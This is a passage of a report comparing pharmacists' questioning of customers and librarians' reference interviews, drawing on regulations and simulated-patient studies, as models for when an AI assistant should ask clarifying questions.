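# Pharmacists' Questions and the Library Reference Interview as Models for What an AI Should Ask

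## Two professions that ask before they hand something over

Pharmacists and librarians both question people before handing over what they came for. Pharmacists ask questions before they sell certain medicines, and librarians use the reference interview to find out what information a library user is looking for. The two professions ask different things, keep different records, and disagree on whether they should ask about a person's reasons. Designers of AI assistants face a similar choice, because an assistant that receives an unclear or sensitive request can ask the user a question instead of answering straight away.

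### A cold medicine and a book on poisons

Suppose a man with a blocked nose walks into a pharmacy in Perth, Western Australia, and asks for pseudoephedrine tablets. Pseudoephedrine is a decongestant, and illicit laboratories can turn it into methamphetamine. The tablets are behind the counter, so he has to talk to the pharmacist, who asks what his symptoms are, how long he has had them, whether he has high blood pressure and what other medicines he takes. Much of this is ordinary care, but the state's rules, set out in WA Health's *Pseudoephedrine*, also require the pharmacist to establish a therapeutic need and sell only an amount that is reasonable for it. The man must also show photographic identification unless the pharmacist already knows him. His name and address go into Project STOP, a database where pharmacists across the state can see in real time what pseudoephedrine a person has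 already bought. The pharmacy must keep its record of the sale for at least two years.

Suppose a woman goes to the reference desk of a public library in the same city and asks for a book on poisons. The librarian asks what she would like to know about them. She might want a list of garden plants that can kill a dog, a history of Victorian murder trials or a toxicology textbook, which are on different shelves. If she wants the list of plants, the librarian may also ask whether she knows the name of the plant, and whether she wants a book to take home or a quick answer. The librarian does not ask who she is or why the subject interests her, though the woman shows her library card if she borrows the book.

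Both scenes are imaginary, though the legal duties in the first are real. By the end, the man has described his health, proved who he is and left a record with his address on it, while the woman has explained what she wants to read.

How much the man has to answer depends a good deal on where he lives. In the United States he could buy the same drug without describing his symptoms. The Food and Drug Administration's *Legal Requirements for the Sale and Purchase of Drug Products Containing Pseudoephedrine* explains that the Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005 moved these products behind the counter or into locked cabinets, capped how much one person can buy and required buyers to show photo identification. The Act does not require a prescription. eCFR's *Retail Sale of Scheduled Listed Chemical Products* (2006), part of the online edition of US federal regulations, limits a buyer to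 3.6 grams of pseudoephedrine a day and requires stores to keep a logbook with the buyer's name, address and signature. It does not require the seller to ask about symptoms or reasons for buying.

British guidance relies more on watching and listening. *Pseudoephedrine and Ephedrine* (2014), a leaflet from the Royal Pharmaceutical Society, the professional body for pharmacists in Great Britain, gives 720 milligrams as the legal limit for a single sale without a prescription. It then lists signs of possible misuse. The customer may be unable to describe any symptoms, give answers that seem rehearsed, or also want lithium batteries and acetone, which can be used to make methamphetamine. Staff can refuse to sell even a lawful quantity if they have reasonable grounds for suspicion. The leaflet also warns that people who buy for illicit purposes can be of any age or background.

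The rules also change over time, sometimes toward less checking. *Legislation changes requirements for pharmacists* (O'Donoghue, 2026) reports that reforms in New South Wales removed the requirement for the state's pharmacists to record pseudoephedrine sales. NSW Health says its new medicines regulation starts on 5 November 2026.

### The classes of medicine

Nobody questions a customer who buys a small pack of painkillers in a supermarket. Whether a seller asks questions depends first on the medicine's legal class, which is usually one of three: general sale, sale under a pharmacist's supervision, or prescription only.

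The United Kingdom's classes, described in *Medicines*, guidance from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), fit this scheme. Any shop can sell a *general sales list medicine* (GSL), such as a small pack of antihistamines for hay fever. Only a pharmacy can sell a *pharmacy medicine* (P), with a pharmacist present, and it usually keeps these medicines off the open shelves. This class includes tablets for emergency contraception and some medicines for erectile dysfunction. A *prescription-only medicine* (POM), such as an antibiotic or an epilepsy drug, requires a prescription from an authorized health professional.

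Behind the classes lies a judgment about risk. British law reserves a medicine for prescription if any one of four things is true:

- it can endanger health, even in correct use, without medical supervision
- people frequently use it incorrectly, in ways that could endanger health
- its activity or side effects need further investigation
- doctors normally give it by injection

General sale is appropriate when the hazard to health, the risk of misuse and the need for special precautions are all small, and wider sale would be convenient for buyers. Pharmacy medicines fall between these two tests. According to the MHRA, staff selling them may ask questions to make sure the medicine is appropriate and to check whether the buyer should see a doctor instead.

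A drug such as ibuprofen can be in several classes at once, depending on the pack size, the dose and the condition it is meant to treat. A shopper may face no questions when buying a small pack but several when buying a large one, so the questions depend on the quantity and the use as well as the drug.

Australia sorts medicines and chemicals into ten *schedules*, and the Therapeutic Goods Administration's *Scheduling basics* gives their official names. The middle level is divided into Schedules 2 and 3. *Scheduling of medicines and poisons*, from the public health information service Healthdirect, explains that Schedule 2 medicines are available on pharmacy shelves, with a pharmacist or assistant on hand to give advice. Schedule 3 medicines stay behind the counter, and customers can buy them only after talking to a pharmacist, according to Find Pharmacy's *The Benefits of Your Local Pharmacy*.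 Although Schedule 2 is called "Pharmacy Medicine", a British pharmacy medicine is more like Schedule 3, because customers usually cannot pick it up for themselves. Each state and territory applies the schedules through its own law, so rules can differ, as they do between Perth and Sydney over recording pseudoephedrine.

The United States has two main classes of medicine, prescription and nonprescription, which date from a 1938 federal act and its later amendments, according to the Texas State Board of Pharmacy's *Why do I need a prescription from a doctor for some medications*. It had no general class of medicines under a pharmacist's supervision when *Nonprescription Drugs* (2009), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, examined the case for one. Supporters expected such a class to make more drugs available without a prescription and to use pharmacists' expertise. Opponents feared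 that it would put drugs behind the counter that would otherwise have gone on open sale, and doubted that pharmacists could provide the service well.

GAO also compared how five countries classified the same 86 drugs. The United States required a prescription for more of them than Australia or the United Kingdom did, but it also put more of them on open sale than any of the other four countries. American buyers were thus more likely either to need a prescription or to be able to buy a drug without seeing a professional. The comparison could not show how a class between prescription and open sale affects overall access, and GAO called the effect unclear.

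| Level of control | United Kingdom | Australia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| General sale | General sales list (GSL) | Unscheduled | Nonprescription, or over-the-counter (OTC) |
| Sale through a pharmacy | Pharmacy medicine (P) | Schedule 2, Pharmacy Medicine; Schedule 3, Pharmacist Only Medicine | No general class |
| Prescription only | Prescription-only medicine (POM) | Schedule 4, Prescription Only Medicine; Schedule 8, Controlled Drug, for drugs such as morphine | Prescription |

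Pseudoephedrine fits awkwardly in the American column because it is behind the counter under an anti-methamphetamine law that the Drug Enforcement Administration enforces, and the seller does not have to be a pharmacist. A December 2024 rule created another partial exception (FDA, 2024). It lets a company sell certain drugs without a prescription if it adds a further condition, such as a questionnaire that tells buyers whether the drug is right for them.

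The phrase "over the counter" also has more than one meaning. American officials describe the 2005 law as a ban on over-the-counter sales of pseudoephedrine, although no federal rule requires a prescription for it. In Britain the phrase is informal and covers both general sales list and pharmacy medicines. In this report, an over-the-counter medicine is any medicine sold without a prescription, whether or not a pharmacist must supervise the sale.

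### What a reference desk does

A library reference desk has nothing like these classes. Patrons can go there, in person or online, for a librarian's help in finding something out. *Definition of Reference* (2021), from the Reference and User Services Association, a division of the American Library Association, defines the work as "providing assistance by using expertise in response to an information need". The need must be current, which separates reference from workshops and lessons planned in advance. The patron usually starts the conversation, but a librarian who notices someone struggling at a catalog terminal may also start it.

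Reference librarians identify sources that patrons can trust, show them how to search for themselves, help them interpret a manual or a citation guide, and refer them elsewhere when someone else can help more. They do this in person and by telephone, chat, text message and video. RUSA's list of their tasks includes the reference interview, the conversation in which a librarian learns what a patron wants to find, but it does not include deciding whether the patron ought to have it.

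The two professions differ in aim as much as in manner. MHRA says the principle behind the British medicine classes is to give people timely access to effective treatment while reducing the risk of harm from improper use. RUSA says the aim of reference work is to ensure that users can find the resources they need when they want them. Both aims include access, but only MHRA's includes reducing harm. A pharmacist therefore has a reason to question a customer even when the request is clear, while a librarian who follows the RUSA definition may not need to ask anything.

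### Five kinds of question

The five kinds of question below are this reference's own categories, not ones that pharmacists or librarians use. Comparing the two professions requires a common vocabulary, and neither has one that fits the other. The library examples illustrate the categories but do not imply that librarians ask, or should ask, every kind of question.

| Kind | What it finds out | Pharmacy example | Library example |
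|---|---|---|---|
| Need question | What the person wants | "Are you after something for a blocked nose or for a cough?" | "What would you like to know about poisons?" |
| Safety question | Whether the thing requested could hurt this user | "Do you take any other medicines?" | "Do you have a health condition that the diet in this book could make worse?" |
| Understanding question | Whether the person knows how to use what they are getting | "How many of these will you take, and how often?" | "Can you show me how you would search for the next article?" |
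| Purpose question | Why the person wants the thing | "What do you need this for?" | "Why do you want a book on poisons?" |
| Identity check | The person's name or age, or whether they hold a document or license | "May I see some photo identification?" | "May I see your library card?" |

Need questions and purpose questions are easy to confuse because a patron may answer a need question by stating her purpose. If the librarian asks the woman at the desk what she would like to know about poisons, the woman may well mention her dog. But she could also just say "the ones that grow in gardens," and the librarian would have enough to find the book. If the librarian instead asks "Why do you want a book on poisons?", the woman can't answer without accounting for herself.

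The same question can also check both safety and purpose. "What are your symptoms?" is a safety question when the pharmacist wants to know whether pseudoephedrine suits the customer or whether the problem is something else. In Perth the answer also helps to show that the customer has a medical use for the drug, and RPS treats a customer's failure to describe any symptoms as a sign of misuse. There it is a purpose question too, although nobody has asked the man for his reasons. Checklists do not remove this ambiguity. The first question in WWHAM, a British checklist for counter staff, is who the medicine is for, and the answer bears on both what the customer needs and who might be harmed.

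Identity checks differ somewhat from the other kinds. A buyer of pseudoephedrine in the United States has to prove who he is but doesn't have to give a reason, while the woman at the library could fully explain her interest in poisons without giving her name. Making up a reason on the spot is easier than getting a false document, but even a genuine document doesn't show what its holder intends to do.

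### The same request to an AI assistant

Suppose the woman instead asks an AI assistant which garden plants are poisonous enough to kill. The same question could come from a dog owner, a crime novelist, a parent whose toddler has just eaten some berries, or someone who is thinking of suicide. The assistant often has only the typed question to go on, so it doesn't know who is asking or why.

The pharmacist in Perth can see the man's face and has his identification and a list of his earlier purchases. An assistant that receives only text can't observe several of the signs in the RPS leaflet, such as a customer avoiding eye contact or waiting until the shop is busy. Its position is closer to that of a librarian who answers patrons by chat, and both provide information. But the pharmacist's practice is also relevant, because acting on advice about a drug or a plant can affect a user's health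 much as taking a box of tablets can.

Four responses are open to an assistant in this position:

- **Answer.** It names the plants and explains how poisonous they are. The dog owner gets what she needs, and so does anyone with worse intentions.
- **Refuse.** It declines to give the information. That withholds it from a person who would misuse it, at least from this source, and also from the parent, who may have very little time.
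- **Answer in part.** It might name the plants, describe the symptoms of poisoning and explain how to get emergency help, but leave out the lethal doses. How well this works depends on whether the missing part is one that the honest user needed.
- **Ask.** It puts a clarifying question to the user, either before its answer or together with it. This takes some of the user's time, and the assistant usually cannot check the reply.

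An assistant can combine these responses, for example by giving emergency advice and asking in the same message whether anyone has eaten the plant. If it asks a question, it also has to decide which one. It could ask what the user wants to know about the plants, whether someone is in danger, whether the user knows what to do in an emergency, why the user is interested, or how old the user is.

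## Questions at the pharmacy counter

The person who serves a customer in a British pharmacy is often a medicine counter assistant, who works under a pharmacist's supervision. According to Watson, Cleland and colleagues (2007), in *Theory-based communication skills training for medicine counter assistants to improve consultations*, assistants supply most of the medicines that people buy without a prescription. Many of them decide what to ask with the help of the WWHAM checklist, whose letters stand for five things to find out:

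- Who will take the medicine
- What symptoms that person has
- How long they have lasted
- Action already taken to treat them
- Medicines the person already uses

Pharmacists use the list too, as do pharmacies in the Netherlands. All five questions can serve as safety checks, and the second also helps staff find out what the customer needs.

### What each question finds out

The customer may be buying for a child, a pregnant partner or an elderly parent, so staff first ask who the medicine is for. The answer can change the dose or rule out the product. In Britain, for example, children under 16 should not take aspirin unless a doctor advises it. If staff skip this question, the customer's other answers may describe the wrong person. *Assessment of counselling for acute diarrhoea in German pharmacies* reports on 84 visits to 21 pharmacies by simulated patients, people trained to pose as customers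 and record what staff do. Staff asked who the medicine was for in 62% of the visits.

A pharmacist can tell from the symptoms whether the product suits the problem and whether the customer should see a doctor. Pharmacy Daily, an Australian trade publication, reported on a study in which pharmacy students posed as customers at 13 Sydney pharmacies in 2015. Some played customers who had symptoms of uncontrolled asthma and asked for a salbutamol inhaler, which relieves asthma attacks. The inhaler would ease such a customer's breathing for a few hours, but a doctor would still need to review the treatment. Almost half of these students left with the inhaler and no referral.

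A pharmacist may need to refer a customer to a doctor if a minor complaint has lasted a long time. In *The quality of non-prescription medicine counselling in Finnish pharmacies* (Alastalo, Siitonen and colleagues, 2023), simulated patients asked for 30 tablets of Burana, a brand of ibuprofen. If asked, they would say that they had had a headache for several weeks, had taken two or three ibuprofen tablets a day throughout, and had not seen a doctor. Frequent use of painkillers can cause headaches, so another pack could prolong the problem. In 68% of these visits, staff asked none of the relevant questions and gave no advice.

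The Finnish case also shows why it helps to ask what the customer has already tried. If a customer has used a treatment properly and it has failed, staff can suggest a different product or seeing a doctor. If the customer has already taken a cold remedy that contains paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States), taking paracetamol tablets as well could lead to an overdose.

Asking about other medicines is the main way to find out whether the product interacts with something the patient already takes. Depending on the answer, staff might sell the product, suggest another or refuse the sale.

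WWHAM has no item for other illnesses, allergies or pregnancy, and the German staff asked about other diseases in only 7% of visits. Sinopoulou and Rutter (2019), in *Approaches to over-the-counter medications teaching in pharmacy education*, describe a longer British checklist, ASMETHOD, which adds the patient's history and any danger symptoms. Neither list includes a question to check the customer's understanding, so an assistant could ask every WWHAM question and sell the right medicine without knowing whether the customer will take one tablet at a time or four.

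### Ibuprofen and a blood thinner

Suppose a 70-year-old woman asks a counter assistant for a pack of ibuprofen. She has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to clots and strokes, and she takes apixaban, an anticoagulant or "blood thinner", to prevent them. Ibuprofen interferes with the platelets that help blood to clot and can damage the stomach lining, so taking the two together makes serious bleeding more likely.

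The assistant asks who the ibuprofen is for, and the woman says it is for herself. Her age is a reason for some caution, because older people are more prone to stomach bleeding, but age alone doesn't decide whether she should take it. She says her knee has ached for two weeks and that she has tried a heat pack. So far, it sounds like an ordinary sore knee.

Then he asks what other medicines she takes, and she mentions apixaban. The assistant fetches the pharmacist, who declines to sell the ibuprofen, suggests paracetamol and advises her to see her doctor if the knee does not improve. If she had said earlier that she had been taking her husband's ibuprofen for two weeks, the pharmacist would also have needed to ask about bruises and black stools, which can be signs of bleeding, and might have sent her to a doctor that day.

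The wording also matters. If the assistant asks "Are you taking anything else?", she may think he means anything else for her knee, and say no. She is less likely to misunderstand "Do you take any prescription medicines, such as a blood thinner?"

Ertl, Chalmers and Bereznicki (2020), in *The Quality of Advice Provided by Pharmacists to Patients*, tested Australian pharmacies with similar cases. Three pharmacy students each visited 14 pharmacies on behalf of an imaginary older relative who took a newer type of anticoagulant. One asked for something for heartburn, which the anticoagulant might have caused. Another asked for arnica cream for bruises, which can be a sign that an anticoagulant is causing bleeding. The third asked for St John's wort, a herbal remedy that interacts with the anticoagulant rivaroxaban.

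Staff handled only 10 of the 41 usable visits correctly. In 20 visits they did not ask about current medicines, so they never learned of the anticoagulant, and they handled all 20 incorrectly. They asked in the other 21 but still handled 11 of those incorrectly. Staff therefore had to learn of the anticoagulant and also know what to do about it. When a pharmacist took part, staff handled 9 of 16 visits correctly, while assistants working alone handled 1 of 25 correctly. The sample was small and the pharmacies had volunteered, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

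### Whether asking leads to better decisions

*Factors predicting the guideline compliant supply (or non-supply) of non-prescription medicines* (Watson, Bond and colleagues, 2006) examines which questions were associated with a correct decision. Ten actors visited 60 pharmacies, using seven scenarios about treatment for vaginal thrush, a common yeast infection. The researchers checked each decision to sell or withhold an antifungal medicine against clinical guidelines.

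Decisions were more likely to follow the guidelines when staff and customers exchanged more information. Questions about symptoms and about other medicines each predicted a correct decision. Pharmacists working alone did better than assistants working alone. The type of pharmacy, its location and the actor made no significant difference. Customers who described symptoms got better decisions than those who named a condition or a product. Staff might ask more questions when they hear symptoms, so the researchers adjusted for the type of request, and visits in which staff covered two or more WWHAM items still had better results.

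Larger and later studies had similar results. In one, mystery shoppers made 521 visits to 36 Sydney pharmacies, and 54% of the visits had an appropriate outcome. An appropriate outcome was more likely when staff scored higher on questioning and when a pharmacist took part.

*Allergic rhinitis self-care advice in community pharmacies* covered visits by simulated patients with hay fever to pharmacies in the Netherlands in 2014, 2016 and 2018. In 2014 and 2018, each extra question about the problem raised the odds of correct advice. The useful questions included one from WWHAM, about other medicines, and two that are not in WWHAM, about when the symptoms occurred and whether the patient had experienced them before. Hay fever tends to return at the same time each year, so these last two questions help to distinguish it from a cold.

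None of these analyses proves that the questions caused the better decisions. A well-trained pharmacist may ask more questions and know more about thrush, and that knowledge could explain part of the link. The evidence is stronger for asking about medicines, because staff can rarely guess that a customer takes an anticoagulant.

Sales can also be appropriate when staff ask very little. For *It's not what you do it's the way that it's measured*, Inch, Porteous and colleagues recorded simulated patients at 18 pharmacies in Scotland and England. They analyzed 68 visits about back pain, sore throats, vomiting and diarrhea, or eye discomfort. Every product sold complied with the terms of its license, and 76% of visits complied with clinical guidelines. But only seven visits met a basic standard for questions and advice that a panel of health professionals and members of the public had drawn up.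 A visit failed if staff left out any required item.

In the back pain case, all 17 visits ended with a suitable product. The customer was 38, had no other illnesses and took no medicines, so forgetting to ask about medicines did no harm. The same omission could put the woman on apixaban in the hospital. Staff who skip a safety question usually see no bad result, so they can't easily learn from experience that the question matters.

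Simulated patients differ somewhat from ordinary customers, who may volunteer information or refuse to give it. *A qualitative non-participant observational study of non-prescription counseling in community pharmacies* describes 275 real encounters observed in the self-care sections of seven Norwegian pharmacies in 2022 and 2023. Staff fully met the national counseling standard in 14.6% of cases. Poor questioning therefore also occurs with real customers, not only with actors following a script.

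### Asking for a product by name

A customer who asks for ibuprofen by brand appears to have already said what they need. Staff often treat the request as settled, even though they don't yet know whether ibuprofen is safe for that customer. In the research that Watson, Cleland and colleagues reviewed, counter assistants asked fewer questions when a customer named a product than when a customer wanted advice about symptoms.

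*Feeding Back Pharmacy Staff on their OTC Dispensing Performance* (Veiga, Lapão and colleagues, 2014) found a similar gap in Portugal. Staff met an average of 63.2% of the technical criteria when simulated patients described symptoms and 31.3% when the patients asked for a product. These averages come from only ten visits.

The Finnish study was much larger, with 292 visits to 146 pharmacies. Alastalo and colleagues scored staff on six areas, such as symptoms, previous treatment and how to use the medicine, with one point for each area that staff asked or gave advice about. Five or six points counted as high quality.

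| What the customer asked for | No questions or advice | High-quality counseling |
|---|---|---|
| Burana (ibuprofen), by name | 68% | 2% |
| Pronaxen (naproxen), by name | 13% | 20% |
| A nasal spray | 1% | 7% |

Ibuprofen and naproxen are similar painkillers, and in both cases the customer asked for a brand. Yet staff who sold naproxen did far better. The rules probably explain much of the difference. Finland keeps naproxen behind the counter, and pharmacists must follow a set protocol when they sell it. Customers can usually pick up ibuprofen from a self-service shelf.

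Just under half of the pharmacists used written material when they sold naproxen. Of those who did, 85% asked about other medical conditions and 70% asked who the medicine was for, compared with 27% and 37% of the rest. The written protocol may not explain the whole difference, because more careful pharmacists may be more likely to use it. Even so, pharmacists can question a customer who asks for a product by name.

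The Dutch hay fever results are compatible with this pattern because the customer's two requests set staff different tasks. When he said he had an allergy, 96% of pharmacies supplied an antihistamine, a standard treatment, but fewer than half gave appropriate advice when he only described symptoms. Once he had supplied the diagnosis, staff only had to match it with a product, whereas with symptoms alone they had to recognize hay fever themselves. Naming a condition makes the sale easier if the customer is right, but it can mislead staff if he is wrong.

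### Checklists and clinical reasoning

The British pharmacy professor Paul Rutter has argued for years that checklists are a poor way to work out what is wrong with a patient. In The Pharmaceutical Journal's *How to use clinical reasoning in pharmacy*, he and a co-author call them a "one size fits all" approach. Staff ask the same questions whatever the patient tells them, so they can waste time on irrelevant questions and miss relevant ones. The article instead recommends clinical reasoning, in which the pharmacist thinks of several possible causes, asks questions that would tell them apart, and revises the list after each answer.

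In one example, a 51-year-old man whose stomach began to hurt after breakfast comes in at lunchtime for antacid tablets. A pharmacist using WWHAM would learn his main symptom, how long it had lasted, whether he had tried anything for it and what medicines he took. Those answers might be enough for the pharmacist to sell him the tablets.

In the article, the pharmacist first asks a man where his pain is. It is in his upper abdomen, which suggests acid reflux, indigestion or an ulcer, though heart trouble can also cause pain there. The pharmacist asks whether the pain spreads, for example down his left arm, and whether walking makes it worse. The man says no to both, which makes a heart problem less likely. He describes the pain as sharp and stabbing and says he had something similar a few months ago, so an ulcer now looks more likely than reflux. The pharmacist should then ask about anti-inflammatory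 painkillers, which can cause ulcers, and about warning signs such as weight loss and black stools. The article concludes that the man should see a doctor.

Both approaches include the question about other medicines, but a pharmacist using clinical reasoning has a particular reason to ask it and knows which drugs to listen for. WWHAM also would not prompt a pharmacist to ask about the man's left arm.

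For *A qualitative study on community pharmacists' decision-making process when making a diagnosis*, Sinopoulou, Summerfield and Rutter (2017) interviewed eight pharmacists in England, partly about how they would deal with a customer who had a headache. All eight still relied on checklists, mostly WWHAM. One said its questions covered "everything that should be covered", while another complained that they made her sound as though she was "blabbering lots of irrelevant questions". Several said they would probe more deeply but could not explain how or why. The researchers judged the pharmacists' reasoning to be poor, and only one pharmacist clearly used clinical reasoning. Eight people recruited by word of mouth cannot represent the whole profession, and what they said in an interview may differ from what they do at the counter.

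A 2019 review by Sinopoulou, Gordon and Rutter found that earlier studies had used checklist items to grade how well staff diagnosed problems. A pharmacist who asked all five questions would score well even if she drew the wrong conclusion. This weakens studies that score the questions themselves, and the Finnish ratings are partly of this kind. It is less of a problem for Watson and Bond's thrush study, which judged the final decision against guidelines.

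The main reply to Rutter is that a checklist and clinical reasoning can work together. *Design of a Pharmacy Curriculum on Patient Centered Communication Skills* describes a Dutch course that teaches students to gather information with a version of WWHAM and to reason from that information to a working diagnosis. In one set of practical exams with simulated patients, pharmacy students centered their questions on WWHAM but always added others, and reached the correct diagnosis in most cases. The hay fever study similarly suggests keeping the general list and adding a few questions for each common condition.

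Checklists also suit counter assistants, who do much of the selling. They aren't trained to diagnose an ulcer, but they can learn to ask about medicines every time and to call the pharmacist when the answer is unfamiliar. Pharmacy Times' *Tip of the week view clinical reasoning as a practice mindset*, a summary of a paper by Rutter and Tim Harrison, acknowledges that protocols have helped pharmacists take on a larger role in self-care.

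Rutter's objection is strongest when a customer has an unexplained symptom, as the man with stomach pain did. It is weaker when the customer wants a known product and the main danger is a drug interaction, because a fixed question about other medicines then gets most of the information needed, provided that the person who hears the answer understands it.

### Why staff do not ask

Veiga and colleagues showed pharmacy staff how they had performed and asked them to explain the gaps. Most were disappointed by their results. Some thought certain questions were irrelevant or believed that the customer already knew about the medicine. Others saw no need to counsel people about cold remedies because these are so common. Staff also felt uncomfortable questioning customers who wanted emergency contraception. The researchers interviewed only five people, all at one pharmacy, so we can't tell from their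 answers how common these reasons are.

For *Does evidence drive pharmacist over-the-counter product recommendations?*, Rutter and Wadesango (2014) interviewed 16 pharmacists in the English West Midlands. Several said that advertising sent customers in with their minds made up, and that advice seldom changed them. Some also described pressure from employers to sell particular products. One owner said of selling remedies without good evidence, "this is what pays my bills". A pharmacy that earns money from a sale has a reason not to ask a question that might prevent it. When an Australian study tested pharmacies with requests for emergency contraception and conjunctivitis treatment, 31.3% oversold or overtreated in some way.

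Lack of time is another common explanation. A presentation on Dutch pharmacies, published by the International Pharmaceutical Federation (FIP), lists crowded waiting areas among the barriers to good advice, along with the belief that WWHAM questions always lead to correct advice. But in the Norwegian study, staff in busier pharmacies met the standard more often than those in quieter ones. The study covered only seven pharmacies, so the busy ones may have differed in other ways, such as having more staff or better training. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that lack of time explains most of the missing questions.

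Training counter assistants helps somewhat. Watson, Cleland and colleagues recruited 30 Scottish assistants for a small randomized trial and offered some of them two four-hour sessions on communication. The trained group asked more questions, especially when customers wanted advice, but its main outcomes did not differ significantly from the control group's. Staff shortages kept some assistants from attending the sessions. Only 18% of consultations complied with professional guidelines at the start of the trial, and compliance remained low.

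*Interventions to enhance effective communication during over-the-counter consultations*, by Seubert, Whitelaw and colleagues, reviewed 11 studies of attempts to improve these conversations. Ten reported improvement in at least some behavior, and most of the programs used face-to-face training with role-play. In the Sydney study, staff received feedback after each mystery shopper's visit, and their questions and decisions improved over time. The study's main results did not include an untrained comparison group, so other changes in the pharmacies could have contributed.

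### Counseling on prescription medicines

When a patient brings in a prescription, a doctor has already chosen the drug. The pharmacist still checks that it is safe, and also has to make sure the patient knows how to take it. *Interventions for improving pharmacist-led patient counselling in the community setting* (Al Aqeel, Abanmy and colleagues, 2018) notes that research has linked pharmacists' counseling with better patient outcomes.

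In the United States, the duty to offer this counseling comes from a budget law, the Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1990 (OBRA '90). Its pharmacy rules took effect in 1993 and apply to patients on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. Most states have since extended the duty to other patients.

Under the act, pharmacists must offer to discuss whatever they consider significant about the prescription. The law lists topics including the dose, how long to take the drug, common severe side effects, interactions, storage and what to do after a missed dose. The patient can turn down the discussion. Pharmacists must also make a reasonable effort to record the patient's age, illnesses, allergies and other medicines.

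The law requires an offer, and a pharmacy can make one in a few words. A clerk may ask "Any questions for the pharmacist?" as the customer reaches for a credit card. Most people say no. Some of them know how to take the medicine, and some have misunderstood the directions without realizing it, so they don't know to ask.

The Indian Health Service, the federal agency that provides care to American Indians and Alaska Natives, developed a different approach. Its pharmacists ask three "prime questions" about a new prescription:

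1. What did your doctor tell you the medicine is for?
2. How did your doctor tell you to take it?
3. What did your doctor tell you to expect?

The patient answers first, and the pharmacist then fills in what is missing or corrects what is wrong. At the end, the pharmacist asks the patient to explain how they will take the medicine, in case anything is still unclear. A patient who already knows everything can show it in a minute and doesn't have to listen to a full explanation.

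Suppose a man with asthma is picking up a new steroid inhaler. He should use it every day to prevent attacks, but he thinks it is for when he feels short of breath. If the clerk asks whether he has any questions, he will say no and go home with the wrong idea. Asking "Do you know how to use this?" wouldn't reveal the mistake either, because he would say yes. But if the pharmacist asks how the doctor told him to take it, he will say "when I can't breathe," and the pharmacist can correct him.

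The first prime question is an understanding question, though it sounds like a purpose question. The pharmacist already accepts that the patient should have the drug and wants to know whether he understands what it is for. The answer can also expose a mistake by the pharmacy. If a woman says her tablets are for blood pressure and the bottle contains a diabetes drug, either someone has made an error or she did not understand the doctor's explanation.

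A patient who can repeat a label correctly may still not know how many tablets to take. In *Literacy and Misunderstanding of Prescription Drug Labels*, Davis, Wolf and colleagues (2006) showed medicine labels to 395 patients at American clinics. Among patients with low literacy, about 71% could correctly state the instruction to take two tablets twice daily, but only about 35% could count out the tablets for a day. A pharmacist who asks "How many will you take tomorrow?" or asks the patient to show the dose is more likely to notice this mistake than one who listens to the patient repeat the label.

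American pharmacies have often done much less than this. Svarstad, Bultman and Mount (2004), in *Patient Counseling Provided in Community Pharmacies*, sent trained shoppers with new prescriptions to 306 pharmacies in eight states. Staff gave 63% of the shoppers some spoken information about their medicines. The figure ranged from 40% to 94% by state and tended to be higher where state rules were stricter. Busy pharmacies counseled less, unlike those in the Norwegian study.

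In 2016, *Chicago Tribune* reporters took pairs of prescriptions for drugs that are dangerous to take together to 255 pharmacies. Staff had both prescriptions, so they didn't need to ask the customer about other medicines to find the interaction. In 52% of the visits, they handed over the drugs without mentioning it.

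## Emergency contraception and the cost of unnecessary questions

Customers and some doctors complain that pharmacists ask too many questions about emergency contraception, although researchers usually fault pharmacists for asking too few questions in general. The morning-after pill, which a woman takes after sex to avoid pregnancy, works mainly by delaying ovulation and is more effective the sooner she takes it. Pharmacies sell two kinds: levonorgestrel, which she should take within 72 hours, and ulipristal, which she can take within 120. The Northern Ireland Formulary, a prescribing guide, rates a copper coil as 20 times more effective than either pill, but a trained clinician has to fit it.

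In the UK, Australia and Germany, women can get either emergency contraceptive pill without a prescription, but only through a pharmacy. A pointless question is harder on a customer who is short of time and would rather not be overheard than on someone buying hay fever tablets.

### Which answers change the decision

Suppose a woman asks for levonorgestrel the day after a condom split. She weighs 80 kilograms and takes carbamazepine for epilepsy. Carbamazepine makes the liver break down hormones faster, so an ordinary dose of levonorgestrel may fail. The Royal College of General Practitioners recommends a copper coil or a double dose for women on such drugs, and warns that levonorgestrel works less well in women over 70 kilograms. The pharmacist therefore needs to know her weight and her medicines, but not whether she has a steady boyfriend.

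Australian Pharmacist, the journal of the Pharmaceutical Society of Australia, similarly lists weight, time since sex, drug interactions and repeated use among the factors that affect the choice of pill. *Do community pharmacies unnecessarily recommend oral emergency contraception?* (Langer, Beck and colleagues, 2026) cites a rule from Germany's Federal Chamber of Pharmacists that a woman does not need emergency contraception if she takes her regular contraceptive pill less than 12 hours late.

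| Question | Does the answer change the pill, the dose or a referral? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| How long ago did you have sex? | Yes | Levonorgestrel has a shorter time limit than ulipristal |
| What other medicines do you take? | Yes | Some make the pills less effective, and women who regularly take steroid tablets for asthma should not use ulipristal |
| How much do you weigh? | Yes | A heavier woman may need ulipristal, a coil or a double dose of levonorgestrel |
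| What contraception do you normally use? | Yes | A late pill may need no treatment, and recent hormone use can make ulipristal less effective |
| When was your last period? | Sometimes | The date can point to an existing pregnancy or set the deadline for fitting a coil |
| Why do you need it? | Partly | A missed pill affects treatment, and a sexual assault may call for a referral |
| How old are you? | Not the pill or the dose | A young customer may need help with consent or safety |
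| Are you in a relationship? | No | Both pills work the same way whatever the answer |

"Why do you need it?" is worded as a purpose question, but it invites the customer to explain her sex life. Her answer is useful if she says she missed a pill, but the pharmacist could learn that less intrusively by asking, "Have you missed any contraceptive pills?"

The right list of questions also changes as the evidence does. British guidance used to tell breastfeeding women to discard their milk for a week after taking ulipristal. The College of Sexual and Reproductive Healthcare withdrew that advice in April 2026, according to the European Consortium for Emergency Contraception's *UK Clinical Guideline on Emergency Contraception Updated* (2026). British pharmacists therefore no longer need to ask about breastfeeding to give that advice.

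### Two tests of the checklists

In *The use of a written assessment checklist*, Schneider, Gudka and colleagues (2013) sent three simulated patients to 100 pharmacies in Western Australia to ask for "the morning after pill". If staff asked, each woman said she had missed one of her regular contraceptive pills. It was one of the inactive tablets at the end of the pack, so she was still protected and did not need emergency contraception.

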